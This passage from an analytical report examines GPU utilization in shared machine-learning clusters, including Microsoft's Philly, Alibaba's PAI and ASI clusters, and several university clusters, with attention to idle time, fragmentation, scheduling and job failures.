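Not all of the 55% was waste. Xiao and colleagues explain that researchers often start many versions of a job and use the early results to decide which to kill. Hyperband, one method they describe, might start 128 trials and stop the worse half after each round. If the rounds were equally long, narrowing the search to one trial would take seven rounds and 254 trial-rounds of computing, compared with 896 for running all 128 trials to the end. The search would use 72% less compute, but Philly would record 97% of what it did use under "killed".

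A killed job may still produce the model its user wanted. On SAKURAONE, the Japanese language-model cluster, cancelled jobs took 73.5% of GPU time and failed jobs only 0.3%. Konishi and colleagues explain that users can't easily know in advance how many steps a language model needs, so they set a high limit and stop the job when the model stops improving.

Some killed jobs do waste GPU time, though. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes jobs that stalled without an error message and held their GPUs until someone noticed and cancelled them. "Killed" covers both these jobs and those stopped by deliberate decision, so nobody can tell how much of Philly's 37.7% was useful.

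Jeon and colleagues' table of failed attempts adds up to about 825,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 458 GPUs running nonstop for all 75 days. The real loss was somewhat smaller if some jobs could resume from saved progress. A few failures taught researchers something about their models. In 84 attempts, for example, training became unstable and diverged, which suggests that the settings were wrong, but together those attempts used only about 43 GPU-hours.

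Some rarer failures used more GPU time than the most common ones. Syntax errors ended 1,132 attempts, typically after 35 seconds, and accounted for 0.3% of the GPU time used by failed attempts. Problems reading input files or data accounted for 24%. Half of these appeared within two minutes, but one in twenty took 35 hours or more to appear, sometimes because the program only then reached corrupted data. Communication failures between parts of a job were rare but accounted for 15%, since they typically happened after 23 hours. Philly also retried failed jobs automatically, which can help after a network fault but can't fix a mistake in the code.

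*An Empirical Study on Program Failures of Deep Learning Jobs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) examined 4,960 Philly jobs that failed because of user mistakes during three weeks in October 2018. In 39.4% of cases, the program could not find a file or folder. One job ran for 40 hours on four GPUs and then crashed because someone had entered the wrong location for the test images, an error that a check at the start would have revealed.

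Zhang and colleagues also examined a random sample of 400 of these failures. Failures during start-up made up 30.8% of the sample but used 0.9% of its GPU time, while failures in the final evaluation of the model made up 24% and used 81%. Four of the six developers they interviewed paid too little attention to the code that runs after training, and some stopped testing once a job had saved its first copy of the model.

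Jeon and colleagues proposed running the first training step of every job on a cheaper machine before giving it the requested GPUs. That would catch many simple errors, but most of those waste little GPU time anyway. It would not have caught the wrong location for the test images, because the job did not use them until training was over. A better check would run every phase of the job, including evaluation, on a tiny amount of data.

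The share of Philly's GPU time that failures took is uncertain. The original study put it at 17.8%, but Hu, Sun and colleagues (2021) put it at over a third in *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters*. They used 103,467 jobs over 83 days from the public trace, which Microsoft's download page describes as a sanitized subset of the workload. This difference in data may explain some of the gap. In SenseTime's clusters in China, Hu and colleagues found a share of 9.3%.

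### The last 0.1% of improvement

Many jobs that passed spent most of their time on very small gains. Jeon and colleagues could track the training loss, a measure of the model's error, in 2,502 jobs. Of these, the jobs that passed spent an average of 62% of their GPU time on the last 0.1% of improvement, and the jobs that were killed spent 56%. About three-quarters of the passed jobs came within 0.1% of their lowest loss in the first 40% of their epochs (passes through the training data).

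Jeon and colleagues suggest stopping a job once its improvement falls below some threshold, which could save a lot of GPU time in a sweep. About 80% of the passed jobs reached their lowest loss only at the very end, so the extra training did help a little. But a researcher comparing sixteen learning rates can usually ignore a difference of 0.1%, unless the leading candidates are that close. A product team might reasonably keep training its final model for the same small gain.

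The 62% would also be hard to save, because nobody knows during a job what its lowest loss will be, and a pause in improvement may not be permanent. The figure also comes from a small sample, covering 2.6% of Philly's jobs and only those whose programs printed their loss in the logs.

### What has changed since 2017

Philly's jobs were small by current standards. Hu and colleagues calculate that the average job used 1.75 GPUs and the largest used 128. Most jobs trained convolutional networks, which were then the standard design for images, or recurrent networks, which process speech and text one piece at a time. Developers have since replaced recurrent networks with transformers for most language work. Current GPUs also do far more arithmetic per second than the P100s in the ResNet-50 test.

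Research and product teams shared Philly, so the 52.3% and the other published averages also combine exploratory experiments with the training of models for Microsoft's products. An experiment and a production job can look the same in the records if they use the same number of GPUs and end in the same way.

At Philly, large jobs had the lowest utilization, but Konishi and colleagues found almost the opposite on SAKURAONE's H100 GPUs in early 2025. Jobs on 17 to 32 servers, which mostly continued the training of large language models, had a median reported utilization of 98.4%. The median was 23.4% for jobs on one server and 17.7% for jobs on two. These small jobs spent about 70–75% of their GPU time below 20% utilization. Many of them prepared data or evaluated models, and the GPUs often waited for CPUs or storage.

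## Alibaba's shared clusters, 2020 and 2025

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, has published records of two large shared clusters, one from 2020 and one from 2025. In the 2020 cluster, most jobs requested only part of a GPU, and the scheduler put several of them on one chip. By 2025, nearly all GPU capacity went to jobs that requested whole GPUs. Much of the unused capacity in 2025 was in GPUs that the scheduler couldn't assign or that users had reserved and left idle. Both clusters ran production services alongside research, so neither set of records measures experiments alone.

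### The 2020 cluster: requests far above use

Alibaba's Platform for Artificial Intelligence (PAI) lets developers train and run models without managing their own machines. *MLaaS in the Wild* (Weng, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) examines records from July and August 2020 for a PAI cluster with 6,742 GPUs. A PAI job consists of tasks, and each task runs as one or more instances, which are copies of the same program. A training job might have ten instances that compute on GPUs and two that store the model's parameters. More than 1,300 users ran 7.5 million instances during the two months.

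Most users asked for much more than their programs used.

| Resource | Median request per instance | Median use per instance |
|---|---|---|
| CPU cores (virtual) | 6 | 1.4 |
| GPUs | 0.5 | 0.042 |
| Main memory | 29 GiB | 3.5 GiB |

The median GPU use was about a twelfth of the median request. About 18% of instances barely used a GPU because they stored parameters or prepared data.

Weng and colleagues describe the 0.042 as use of SMs, but Alibaba's *cluster-trace-gpu-v2020* (2021), the guide to the public data, defines it only as the percentage of a GPU used, averaged over the instance's lifetime. The monitoring software queried NVIDIA's driver, so the figure may be reported GPU utilization, a looser measure than SM activity. If so, SM activity was even lower.

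The 0.042 is also a median over instances, not GPU-hours, and averages over machines are higher. On the eight-GPU machines with older chips, jobs held 74% of the GPUs and average GPU utilization was 18%, so jobs used about 24% of the capacity they held. That is still low, but about three times what the two medians suggest.

### CPU work and CPU contention

Weng and colleagues argue that the programs had enough work for the GPUs, but that competition for other resources, especially CPUs, kept the GPUs waiting.

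In three profiled programs that predict whether a person will click on an advertisement, fetching and preparing the next batch of data on CPUs took about 80% of the running time, and GPU operations took about 10%. Data preparation took 30–90% of each training step for graph neural networks, which learn from linked data such as social networks. Reinforcement-learning jobs ran most of their instances as simulations on CPUs. In the largest of these jobs, which had more than 1,000 instances, the request was for only 0.05 of a GPU per instance.

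To test the effect of competition, the researchers trained a click-prediction model on eight cores of a 48-core machine while the other cores ran artificial work. Training slowed by up to 28% even though the model kept its eight cores, because programs on the same machine also share cache, memory bandwidth and power. Similarly, among tasks in the trace that ran repeatedly, the slowest instances tended to be on machines with busier CPUs, while GPU utilization was about the same for slow and fast instances.

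This evidence supports part of the diagnosis. A 28% slowdown can't explain why a GPU is idle more than 90% of the time. The time programs spend on CPU work explains much more, and it leaves the GPU idle even when nothing else is running on the machine. The median instance also used less than a quarter of the CPU cores it had requested, so many programs probably failed to spread their data preparation over the cores they already had. However, the profiles cover only a few kinds of program, including click prediction, which made up 6.7% of tasks, and graph networks, which made up 2% of instances.

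Some CPU shortages came from how instances were assigned to machines. The eight-GPU machines had 12 virtual cores per GPU, but the instances on them requested 22.8 per GPU. The two-GPU machines had 38.1 virtual cores per GPU, and their instances requested 18.1. Across the whole cluster, the supply of virtual cores slightly exceeded requests, so moving some instances with high CPU requests to two-GPU machines could have eased the shortage without new hardware.

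### How sharing halved the number of GPUs

A PAI user could request a fraction of a GPU, such as 0.25. The scheduler reserved that fraction of the GPU's memory for the instance but did not reserve any SMs, so instances on the same GPU competed for them as needed.

Weng and colleagues estimated the saving by replaying the trace without sharing and counting how many GPUs the jobs would have held in each hour. The real cluster, which used sharing, needed only half as many on average, and 73% fewer at the busiest time of day, around 10 in the morning. Most of the saving came from fitting partial requests onto the same GPU. Four instances that each request a quarter of a GPU need one GPU with sharing and four without it. Sharing didn't make the instances more efficient, and two median instances on one GPU would still have used only about 8% of it.

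Low use also explains why sharing caused little trouble. GPUs were at least 95% busy in only 7% of readings, and an average of 4.5% of those busy GPUs had more than one instance. Multiplying the two suggests that instances were likely to be competing for SMs in about 0.3% of readings, though this is rough because the 4.5% comes from a five-day sample. The researchers did not measure how much sharing slowed instances down, and looking only at busy GPUs would miss competition for memory bandwidth or CPUs.

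Users who accepted sharing also waited less. 90% of their instances started within about 8 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for instances that required one whole GPU and 2.3 hours for those that required more than one.

Alibaba deliberately left some of its best GPUs unallocated. Its scheduler reserved machines with V100s, then its most powerful chips, for jobs that could make good use of them, and packed other jobs onto less advanced chips. Jobs held only 49% of the GPUs in the V100 machines, but in a simulation, this policy cut the average wait for jobs that needed V100s by 68% compared with spreading all jobs evenly. A cluster can therefore have a lower allocation rate because it keeps GPUs free to start important jobs promptly.

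### The 2025 cluster: activity by type of job

*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger cluster, Alibaba Serverless Infrastructure (ASI). The trace covers 155,410 GPUs and 14 million jobs from 81 of the company's departments over six months of 2025. The fleet has seven NVIDIA GPU models and five from other manufacturers, which the paper does not name.

Unlike the PAI trace, the ASI trace records what each job was for. High-priority jobs cost more, and the scheduler never preempts them.

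| Type of job | Share of workload | High-priority share | SM activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development: interactive coding and debugging | 3.4% | 99.6% | lowest of the four |
| Training, including fine-tuning | 19.5% | 94.1% | highest of the four |
| Offline inference: model evaluation, data generation | 21.6% | 1.4% | between development and training |
| Online inference: live services | 54.6% | 99.6% | median 6% |

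Li and colleagues give a median only for online inference and show the other types as curves. They don't define their measure, "GPU SM utilization", or say whether the workload shares are shares of jobs or of GPU-hours. As at PAI, the monitoring software queried the GPU driver, so true SM activity could be lower than these figures.

Development tasks ran the longest because developers leave their sessions open, which keeps the GPU assigned while they read, write code or are away. Since these tasks ranked below online inference, their median SM activity was presumably under 6%.

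Training kept GPUs busy day and night, although users requested fewer GPUs for it at night. Offline inference used its GPUs much less at weekends. Online inference rose and fell with customer traffic, and these services need spare capacity to answer quickly at busy times.

The 6% also covers models that differ widely. Generative models in live services filled 94% of GPU memory but used only 5% of the SMs, while older neural networks used 20% of the memory and 6% of the SMs. Li and colleagues also report a median of 26% for Alibaba's own Qwen language models in online inference, but they do not explain how this fits with the 5% for generative models as a whole.

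Competition for CPUs still reduced GPU activity in 2025. Alibaba runs CPU-only jobs on ASI's GPU machines to use their spare cores. On machines where these jobs used more cores than the GPU jobs did, the median SM activity of training was 10% lower than on other machines.

### Why sharing became rare

In the PAI trace, 81% of tasks requested part of a GPU, and these requests made up 45% of all the GPU capacity requested. In the ASI trace, 15% of tasks requested part of a GPU, and these requests made up only 2% of the capacity requested. *GFS* (Duan, Xu et al., 2025) reports an even sharper change in Alibaba's production clusters. In July 2020, about 80% of program instances requested part of a GPU. In October 2024, almost none did, and 70% requested all eight GPUs of a server.

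ASI still offers sharing, so users are choosing not to use it. Li and colleagues give two reasons:

- Jobs on the same GPU can slow each other down, and NVIDIA's tools for separating them divide the chip too coarsely. This is a serious problem for a live service that must answer within a fixed time.
- Generative models need a lot of memory for their parameters and for intermediate results, so there is often no room for another job.

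The remaining requests come almost entirely from image-recognition and recommendation models. PAI and ASI are separate clusters with different users, which may explain some of the change.

These reasons apply much less to small experiments. A researcher testing a small model has no customers waiting for an answer, and the model may leave most of the memory free. The decline at ASI is therefore weak evidence against sharing GPUs between experiments.

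Alibaba has since resumed sharing GPUs for inference on language models with irregular traffic. Its Aegaeon system serves up to seven models on a single GPU, according to Alibaba Cloud. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba says new pooling system cut Nvidia GPU use by 82 percent* reports that Aegaeon reduced the number of GPUs needed from 1,192 to 213 in a test lasting several months. The system does not improve GPU utilization in training.

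### The new forms of fragmentation

Jobs that share GPUs can leave unusable fractions of a chip behind. These fractions accounted for almost none of ASI's unusable capacity, and three other causes had replaced them.

**Stranded GPUs.** A job that takes two GPUs of an eight-GPU server leaves six that can't serve a job needing a whole server.

A server can run out of CPU cores before all its GPUs are in use. One of ASI's eight-GPU servers may have 192 CPU cores. Six single-GPU jobs that each take 32 cores would use them all, leaving none for jobs on the other two GPUs.

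**Network position.** Each of ASI's access switches connects 256 to 512 GPUs. In Alibaba's benchmark, GPUs under the same switch exchanged training results with 27% more bandwidth than GPUs under different switches. Users with large jobs therefore often require all their GPUs to be under one switch, so they can't combine its GPUs with free ones under other switches.

Fragmentation losses depend heavily on how many GPUs and CPU cores a job needs. About 5% of ASI's idle GPUs were unusable for a job that needed one GPU and eight CPU cores. The figure was 17% for eight GPUs with 64 cores and 28%, or about 9,000 GPUs, for eight GPUs with 128 cores. Small experiments lose little to fragmentation because they fit into gaps that larger jobs can't use.

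Requiring all of a job's GPUs to be under one switch was more restrictive. Li and colleagues counted how many 128-GPU jobs the cluster could have started at once. With NVIDIA's H20 chips, it could have started 32 if jobs could span several switches, but only 17 if each had to stay under one. With A100s, the number fell from eight to zero.

Users also restrict the scheduler by asking for a particular chip, which they did for only 6% of tasks at PAI but more than 99% of jobs at ASI. One of the non-NVIDIA chips was unpopular at first because its software was poorly tuned, so it ran generative models at 80% of the H20's speed despite having better specifications. After Alibaba's engineers improved the software, users requested 2.5 times as many of these chips for high-priority jobs.

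### Emptying servers by moving jobs

Alibaba's remedy for stranded GPUs and CPU shortages is to move running jobs together, so that some servers become completely free. Its program for this is called iterative partitioned consolidation (IPC), and it works as follows:

1. It takes a snapshot of all servers and jobs, and divides the servers at random into groups of about 500. It handles the groups in parallel to save time.
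2. In each group, it starts with the servers that are easiest to empty, usually those with the fewest jobs.
3. It looks for another server with room for each job. If no server has room, it tries to make some by moving other jobs first, in a chain of limited length. For example, it might move a job from server C to server D, then one from B to C, and finally the original job from A to B.
4. If it can't find a place for every job on a server, it leaves that server alone.
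5. It repeats the process with new groups, up to five times. There is little further gain after the third round.

The program leaves in place the 40% of tasks that Alibaba has marked as too important to move. To move a job, it starts a new copy before stopping the old one. That suits inference, where the new copy can take over incoming requests, but a training job would also have to carry over its progress, which the paper doesn't discuss.

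IPC produces a plan in less than two minutes, but not the best possible one, because finding that would take too long. An exact solver needed about five minutes for 25 servers and two days for 100.

In a replay of two months of records, it reduced the number of partly filled servers by 20.2%. Moving jobs together makes more idle GPUs available to large jobs but doesn't change the number of idle GPUs, so the reduction doesn't mean 20.2% more computation. The benefit depends on whether large jobs are waiting.

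For the network problem, ASI's scheduler tries to place each large job under as few switches as possible. It measures how spread out a job is by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the job's GPUs under switch i. With natural logarithms, a 128-GPU job under one switch has an entropy of 0. Splitting it into 120 and 8 gives 0.23, and splitting it evenly between two switches gives 0.69. The scheduler adds one switch at a time, choosing the one that gives the lowest entropy. This finds the best placement for one job but not for several competing jobs. Li and colleagues give no figure for the overall benefit.

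### SpotGPU: lending out reserved GPUs

Many of ASI's GPUs were idle because departments had reserved them for busy hours, equipment failures and sales events, not because of fragmentation. Alibaba's SpotGPU system lends these and other free GPUs to low-priority "spot" jobs. Users pay less for these jobs, which may lose their GPUs at any time.

1. **The owner releases the GPUs.** A department can mark a task as "Standby" for some hours in return for a rebate. SpotGPU stops sending requests to the task and puts its program to sleep, but keeps its software environment loaded so that it can restart quickly. Standby capacity peaks around midnight, at up to 10,000 GPU-hours.
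2. **Spot jobs move in.** On average, they use 90% of the Standby hours. The scheduler places them near other spot jobs where possible, and on servers where it has rarely had to evict anyone.
3. **The owner needs the GPUs back.** SpotGPU warns the spot job, which has up to 60 seconds to save its work and exit. Evictions take 13 seconds on average, and SpotGPU has to force fewer than 5% of them.

New high-priority jobs can also displace spot jobs when no suitable GPUs are free. The scheduler then chooses the spot jobs whose removal would waste the least work. For each one it calculates

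cost = number of GPUs × time since the job last saved its progress

Suppose a new job needs four GPUs, and two servers are each running a four-GPU spot job. The first job saved its progress ten minutes ago and the second two hours ago. Evicting the first would waste 40 GPU-minutes of work and evicting the second would waste 480, so the scheduler evicts the first. SpotGPU's scheduler finished spot tasks in 24% less time than a simpler one that evicted jobs at random and ignored past evictions.

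Li and colleagues write that SpotGPU raised ASI's average allocation rate from 68% to 93%. The 68% is the share of GPUs that high-priority jobs held, and the 93% adds the spot jobs that ran in the same period. The two figures therefore do not show the cluster before and after SpotGPU. Without the system, some of the spot work would probably have run at high priority or waited for GPUs that were free anyway.

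Duan and colleagues compare January and October 2024 for GFS, a closely related Alibaba scheduler. They report that allocation rates rose by 7% for A10s, 14% for A100s and 23% for A800s, and that evictions of spot tasks fell below 10% of runs. But their dates conflict. They put the A10 allocation rate at 84.6% in the October 2024 data they use to describe the original problem, and at 98.7% in the same month with GFS running. The improvement is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

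### A higher allocation rate is not higher SM activity

SpotGPU allocates more of a cluster's GPUs to jobs, but it doesn't change how heavily those jobs use them. Suppose high-priority jobs hold 68 of a cluster's 100 GPUs at an average SM activity of 10%, which is equivalent to 6.8 fully active GPUs. If spot jobs take another 25, allocation rises from 68% to 93%, but the first 68 GPUs still average 10%.

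| SM activity of the spot jobs | Allocation rate | Equivalent fully active GPUs | Average SM activity of allocated GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spot jobs | 68% | 6.8 | 10% |
| 5% | 93% | 8.05 | 8.7% |
| 40% | 93% | 16.8 | 18% |

Spot jobs raise the allocation rate equally whether they run at 5% or 40% SM activity, but they add less than a fifth to the cluster's SM activity at 5% and more than double it at 40%.

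ASI probably did better than the 5% case, since 98.6% of offline inference ran at low priority and offline inference keeps GPUs busier than live services do. But Li and colleagues don't publish SM activity with and without spot jobs. Duan and colleagues write that GFS is designed to improve allocation, not utilization, and they leave better use of SMs and tensor cores to future work.

### Where the experiments are in these traces

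The PAI trace doesn't distinguish research from production, so its median of 0.042 GPUs covers both. The scheduler had no information on whether a program was training a model or running one, and Alibaba later labeled only about 9% of instances by type of workload. About 65% of tasks ran at least five times with matching scripts, settings and data sources, and many of these were regular batches of inference. Researchers usually change something between experiments, so the typical PAI instance may not have been an experiment.

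ASI's labels are more useful, but experiments fall under several of them. Development covers prototyping and debugging. Training combines trial runs with the fine-tuning of production models, and one generative-AI job in the trace used more than 2,000 high-end GPUs at once and 800,000 GPU-hours in total. Offline inference includes both model evaluations and data generation. None of these categories gives an SM figure for exploratory work alone.

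The 6% median is for online inference, so it is not a sound estimate for experiments. Development had even lower activity but was only 3.4% of the workload. If that share is measured in GPU-hours, eliminating all idle time in development sessions would free less than 3.4% of the GPU time that ASI's jobs held. Development could take a much larger share on a cluster used only for research.

ASI doesn't include the pretraining of Alibaba's largest models, which runs on separate clusters with the most advanced chips, so its trace can't show how experiments compare with flagship runs at the same company. *Tessera* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for that kind of pretraining, with trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts models.

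Experiments could use more spot capacity than they did at ASI, where only 5.9% of training jobs and 0.4% of development jobs ran at low priority. Developers have good reason to avoid spot capacity, because an eviction would end an interactive session. A hyperparameter sweep that saves its progress regularly would lose much less if evicted, and it could run overnight, when the most Standby capacity is available.

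## University and institute clusters: long queues beside idle GPUs

On a research cluster at Princeton University, the median wait was almost two hours for single-GPU jobs and two days for multi-GPU jobs, while the GPUs averaged 29% SM activity. Sheinberg and colleagues took these measurements over ten days in autumn 2024, on 319 NVIDIA A100s shared by 150 people from 12 departments. Their software sampled every GPU ten times a second.

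Half of the single-GPU jobs averaged less than 5% SM activity, and only a tenth averaged more than 50%. These figures count each job equally, however long it ran. Of the jobs that ran for more than eight hours, a third averaged above 50%, which helps to explain how the whole cluster could reach 29% when the typical job averaged less than 5%.

The 29% is an average over the entire cluster, including any GPUs that no job had reserved. Sheinberg and colleagues don't report what share of the GPUs was reserved. If it was 90%, for example, SM activity on the reserved GPUs averaged about 32%.

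### Why jobs wait while GPUs are idle

The length of a queue depends on how many GPUs jobs have reserved, even if those jobs compute very little. Jobs at Princeton don't share GPUs, so a job with 5% SM activity keeps other jobs off its GPU just as a job with 95% does. Some systems reserve whole servers. On Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, each job gets all four GPUs of every server it runs on. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) reports that about 75% of Polaris jobs ran GPU kernels for at most half of their run time.

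Jobs that need several GPUs wait longer because of gang scheduling, which starts a job only when all the GPUs it needs are free at once. Only about 5% of Princeton's jobs asked for more than one GPU, but those jobs took 26% of the reserved GPU time. Sheinberg and colleagues suggest that the long queue may discourage people from asking for more than one.

Inaccurate time requests make the waiting worse. Users must set a time limit for each job in advance, and the scheduler stops the job when the time is up. Suppose a four-GPU job can start in six hours, when the last of its GPUs becomes free. The other three are already free, and the scheduler can use them for jobs with time limits of six hours or less. If a researcher requests 24 hours to be safe for a job that needs only two, the scheduler can't run it on one of them, so her job waits while the GPU sits idle.

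Only about 20% of the time requests at Princeton were within a factor of two of the actual run time, and many were off by more than a factor of ten. About 34% of jobs hit their time limit. These jobs ran for exactly the time requested, so Sheinberg and colleagues must have counted them as underestimates. If so, the remaining 46% or so of jobs requested more than twice the time they used.

Requesting too much time means a longer wait, but users have a good reason to do it, because a job that runs out of time can lose all its unsaved work. Not every time-out was a loss, though, since some jobs save their progress and run until the limit on purpose, and interactive sessions often end that way too.

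Quotas can also keep jobs waiting while GPUs are free. In *DeepShare*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) profiled a university cluster of 219 V100s and A100s for one week. The university had divided the cluster into 12 parts, each with a fixed monthly quota. People submitted most of their jobs in daytime bursts, which used up a group's quota while capacity elsewhere was idle. GPU compute utilization averaged 19.8%.

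Queueing delays affected short exploratory jobs most on this cluster. These jobs ran for a median of under 30 minutes but waited a median of 47 minutes, because the scheduler started jobs in order of arrival and had no estimate of their length. They made up 62% of submissions but used only 11% of GPU-hours, so running them first would have delayed the long jobs very little. *DeepShare* mainly describes a scheduler that addresses these problems, and a later section covers that scheduler.

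GPUs can be just as idle where there is no queue. *AI-Enabling Workloads on Large-Scale GPU-Accelerated System* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2022) examined 125 days on MIT SuperCloud, a 448-GPU machine that serves mostly AI research. The machine had enough GPUs for its users, and 70% of GPU jobs started within a minute, but the median job's reported GPU utilization was only 16%. Adding GPUs would therefore shorten Princeton's queue but probably not raise any job's SM activity. Better use of each GPU shortens a queue only if jobs finish sooner or several can run on one GPU at once.

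### Most of the loss is inside running jobs

The wholly idle jobs at Princeton, about 18% of the total, held only 2.8% of the reserved GPU time. Suppose, for simplicity, that jobs had reserved every GPU for the whole ten days. Each 100 GPU-hours would then divide as follows:

- 29 hours' worth of SM activity
- 2.8 hours in jobs that never used their GPU
- about 68 hours lost in jobs that used their GPU only some of the time, or only some of its SMs

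Cancelling every completely idle job would therefore recover about 4% of the unused SM time. If jobs had reserved fewer GPUs, some of the 68 hours would have been on unreserved GPUs instead.

In one 16-GPU job from electrical engineering, for example, the GPUs alternated between computing for about six seconds and stopping for one, for 12 hours. The network link between the servers was saturated for two seconds at a time, so the GPUs were probably waiting for each other's results. The pauses took up one-seventh of the job's 192 GPU-hours, or about 27 (Sheinberg and colleagues give 21). Measurements taken every ten seconds would have averaged out the pauses.

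SuperCloud's records also support this. Li, Arora and colleagues took readings every tenth of a second for 2,149 jobs. The median job in this sample used its GPU in some way for 84% of its run time. Since median utilization was only 16%, kernels probably ran briefly, with frequent gaps, even while a job was active, though the two medians come from different sets of jobs. Usage also varied widely, and a quarter of the sampled jobs used their GPUs for 14% of the time or less.

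Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, measured the pauses directly. They recorded 756 GPUs on a university's AI cluster every second for 31 days in February and March 2026. Among jobs that lasted at least two hours, GPU time divided into three states:

| State of the GPU | Definition | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Deep idle | no program loaded | 24% |
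| Execution-idle | program loaded, but compute and memory activity below 5% and almost no data moving, for at least five seconds | 15% |
| Active | anything above those thresholds | 61% |

GPUs thus did almost no work for 39% of the time these jobs held them. The median execution-idle pause lasted nine seconds, and a tenth lasted more than 44 seconds. A GPU also uses a lot of power during these pauses, because its clock usually stays fast while a program is loaded. One L40S drew about 110 watts during a pause and 35 watts after the program had ended.

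Lei and colleagues could not inspect the users' programs, so they examined each GPU's activity just before it paused. Heavy traffic between the GPU and its server's CPUs preceded 48% of pauses, and heavy network traffic preceded 17%. Both patterns suggest that the program was waiting for data. Another 33% of pauses came directly after computation, as happens when a training program waits for other GPUs to finish.

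Once their programs had loaded, training jobs were execution-idle 13% of the time, batch inference jobs 12%, and services answering live requests 61%. About 15% of all the jobs were execution-idle more than half the time, so fixing a minority of jobs could recover a good part of the loss.

Lei and colleagues attribute deep idle time within jobs to preparation, such as downloading a large model before starting a program on the GPU. They excluded jobs under two hours to leave out debugging and interactive sessions, but this doesn't exclude sessions that someone leaves open all day, which may account for part of the 24%.

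### Idle interactive sessions

Interactive sessions for writing and debugging code leave GPUs idle on research clusters, as they did at Alibaba. Li, Arora and colleagues divided SuperCloud's jobs into four categories, largely by how each job ended.

| Category | Share of jobs | Share of GPU-hours | Median reported utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature: finished normally | 59.8% | 39.0% | 21% |
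| Exploratory: stopped by the user | 17.7% | 34.4% | 15% |
| Development: debugging and test runs | 19.0% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Interactive: ran until the time limit | 3.5% | 18.2% | 0% |

Interactive sessions took so many GPU-hours because they kept their GPUs until they reached a time limit of 12 or 24 hours. At least three-quarters of these sessions had an average utilization of about 0%. The categories are rough, since a training run that reached its time limit would count as interactive. A hyperparameter sweep trial that finished normally would count as mature, so experiments probably took more than the 61% of GPU-hours in the other three rows.

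Interactive work made up a much smaller share of the work on CloudBrain-I, a cluster of about 1,100 GPUs at Peng Cheng Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. *Tear Up the Bubble Boom* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 328 days of the cluster's records from 2020 and 2021. It counted GPU time as idle if a job used neither the GPU's processors nor its memory for at least a minute.

By this definition, debugging jobs wasted 77.7% of their GPU time. About half of the waste came from pauses during the session, and the rest from GPUs the job never used. About 40% of debugging jobs reached or exceeded the eight-hour limit, partly because people forgot to stop them. This waste was only 3.3% of the cluster's total GPU time, which means that debugging jobs held about 4% of the total. All other jobs left their GPUs idle 12.5% of the time, but that idle time made up 12.0% of the cluster's total.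 Although debugging was the least efficient activity on CloudBrain-I, it accounted for only about a fifth of the wholly idle GPU time.

Interactive work took 4% of CloudBrain-I's GPU time and 18% of SuperCloud's, perhaps partly because of CloudBrain-I's shorter limit. SuperCloud's operators had also designed it for interactive use, including by beginners.

On CloudBrain-I, 24% of jobs left at least one of their GPUs completely unused, and Yang and colleagues suspect that some users had set up multi-GPU training incorrectly. On SuperCloud, about 40% of multi-GPU jobs left half or more of their GPUs idle.

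Several universities now cancel idle jobs automatically:

- Princeton University's *Job Defense Shield* can cancel a job after two hours at 0% utilization.
- The University of Florida allows one hour at 0%, according to UFIT Research Computing's *Idle GPU Policy and Guidance*.
- Northeastern Research Computing's *IdleBot* emails the user after 15 minutes of low use and cancels the job after an hour.
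- The University of Virginia cancels jobs that leave a GPU unused for their first three hours, or later for five hours in a row, if the user ignores two warnings. UVA Research Computing's *User Notification and Enforcement* (2025) gives long queues as the reason.

Rules triggered by 0% utilization don't affect a job that runs at 5% for a week, or a session in which somebody runs a short test every 50 minutes. If the rules had worked perfectly and instantly, they would have freed 2.8% of the reserved GPU time at Princeton. They could have freed much more on SuperCloud, where idle sessions held up to 18%.

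Telling users about their low utilization might achieve more than cancelling their jobs would. Kaczmarski, Narębski and Przymus (2026), in *Underutilization in Research GPU Clusters*, surveyed 33 users of a cluster at Warsaw University of Technology, where the queues were often congested. They found that 47% rarely or never checked their GPU utilization, and many assumed that the scheduler handled efficiency. 88% said they would change their settings if shown a problem. The sample is small, and the 88% figure measures only what users intend to do.

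### The five clusters compared

| Cluster | Period | GPUs | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | 10 days, autumn 2024 | 319 A100 | SM activity, averaged over the cluster | 29% |
| University cluster in *DeepShare* | one week, date not given; published 2026 | 219 V100 and A100 | GPU compute utilization, averaged over the week | 19.8% |
| University AI cluster (Lei and colleagues) | 31 days, February–March 2026 | 756 of six types, mostly L40 or L40S | share of GPU time with visible activity, in jobs of two hours or more | 61% |
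| MIT SuperCloud | 125 days; published 2022 | 448 V100 | reported GPU utilization, median over jobs | 16% |
| CloudBrain-I | 328 days, 2020–21 | about 1,100, mostly V100 | reported GPU utilization, averaged over jobs | 21.2% |

Lei and colleagues counted a GPU as active if it exceeded a single threshold, so one with 6% SM activity qualified. Their 61% therefore does not mean that their cluster was twice as efficient as Princeton's. If SM activity averaged 48% during the active periods, the overall figure would be 29%, the same as Princeton's.

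The figures for SuperCloud and CloudBrain-I are reported utilization, so true SM activity was lower. (Li, Arora and colleagues call their measure SM utilization, but they took it from nvidia-smi.) But both figures count jobs rather than GPU-hours. If long jobs kept their GPUs busier, as they did at Princeton, an average over GPU-hours would be higher.

### How far this applies to AI companies

Princeton's 29% is weak evidence about AI research, because most of the cluster's work was in other fields. Chemistry took 38.2% of the reserved GPU time and chemical and biological engineering another 22.7%, or about 61% together. Computer science took 4.9%, so its jobs could have averaged anything from 0% to 100% SM activity without changing the cluster's average by more than about five percentage points. Other departments also trained neural networks, and the 16-GPU job from electrical engineering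 was probably an example, but Sheinberg and colleagues don't report SM activity by field.

Utilization was also low on clusters outside chemistry. CloudBrain-I was built for deep learning, and Lei and colleagues studied an AI cluster. But both clusters belonged to research institutions, which differ from companies in several ways that affect utilization.

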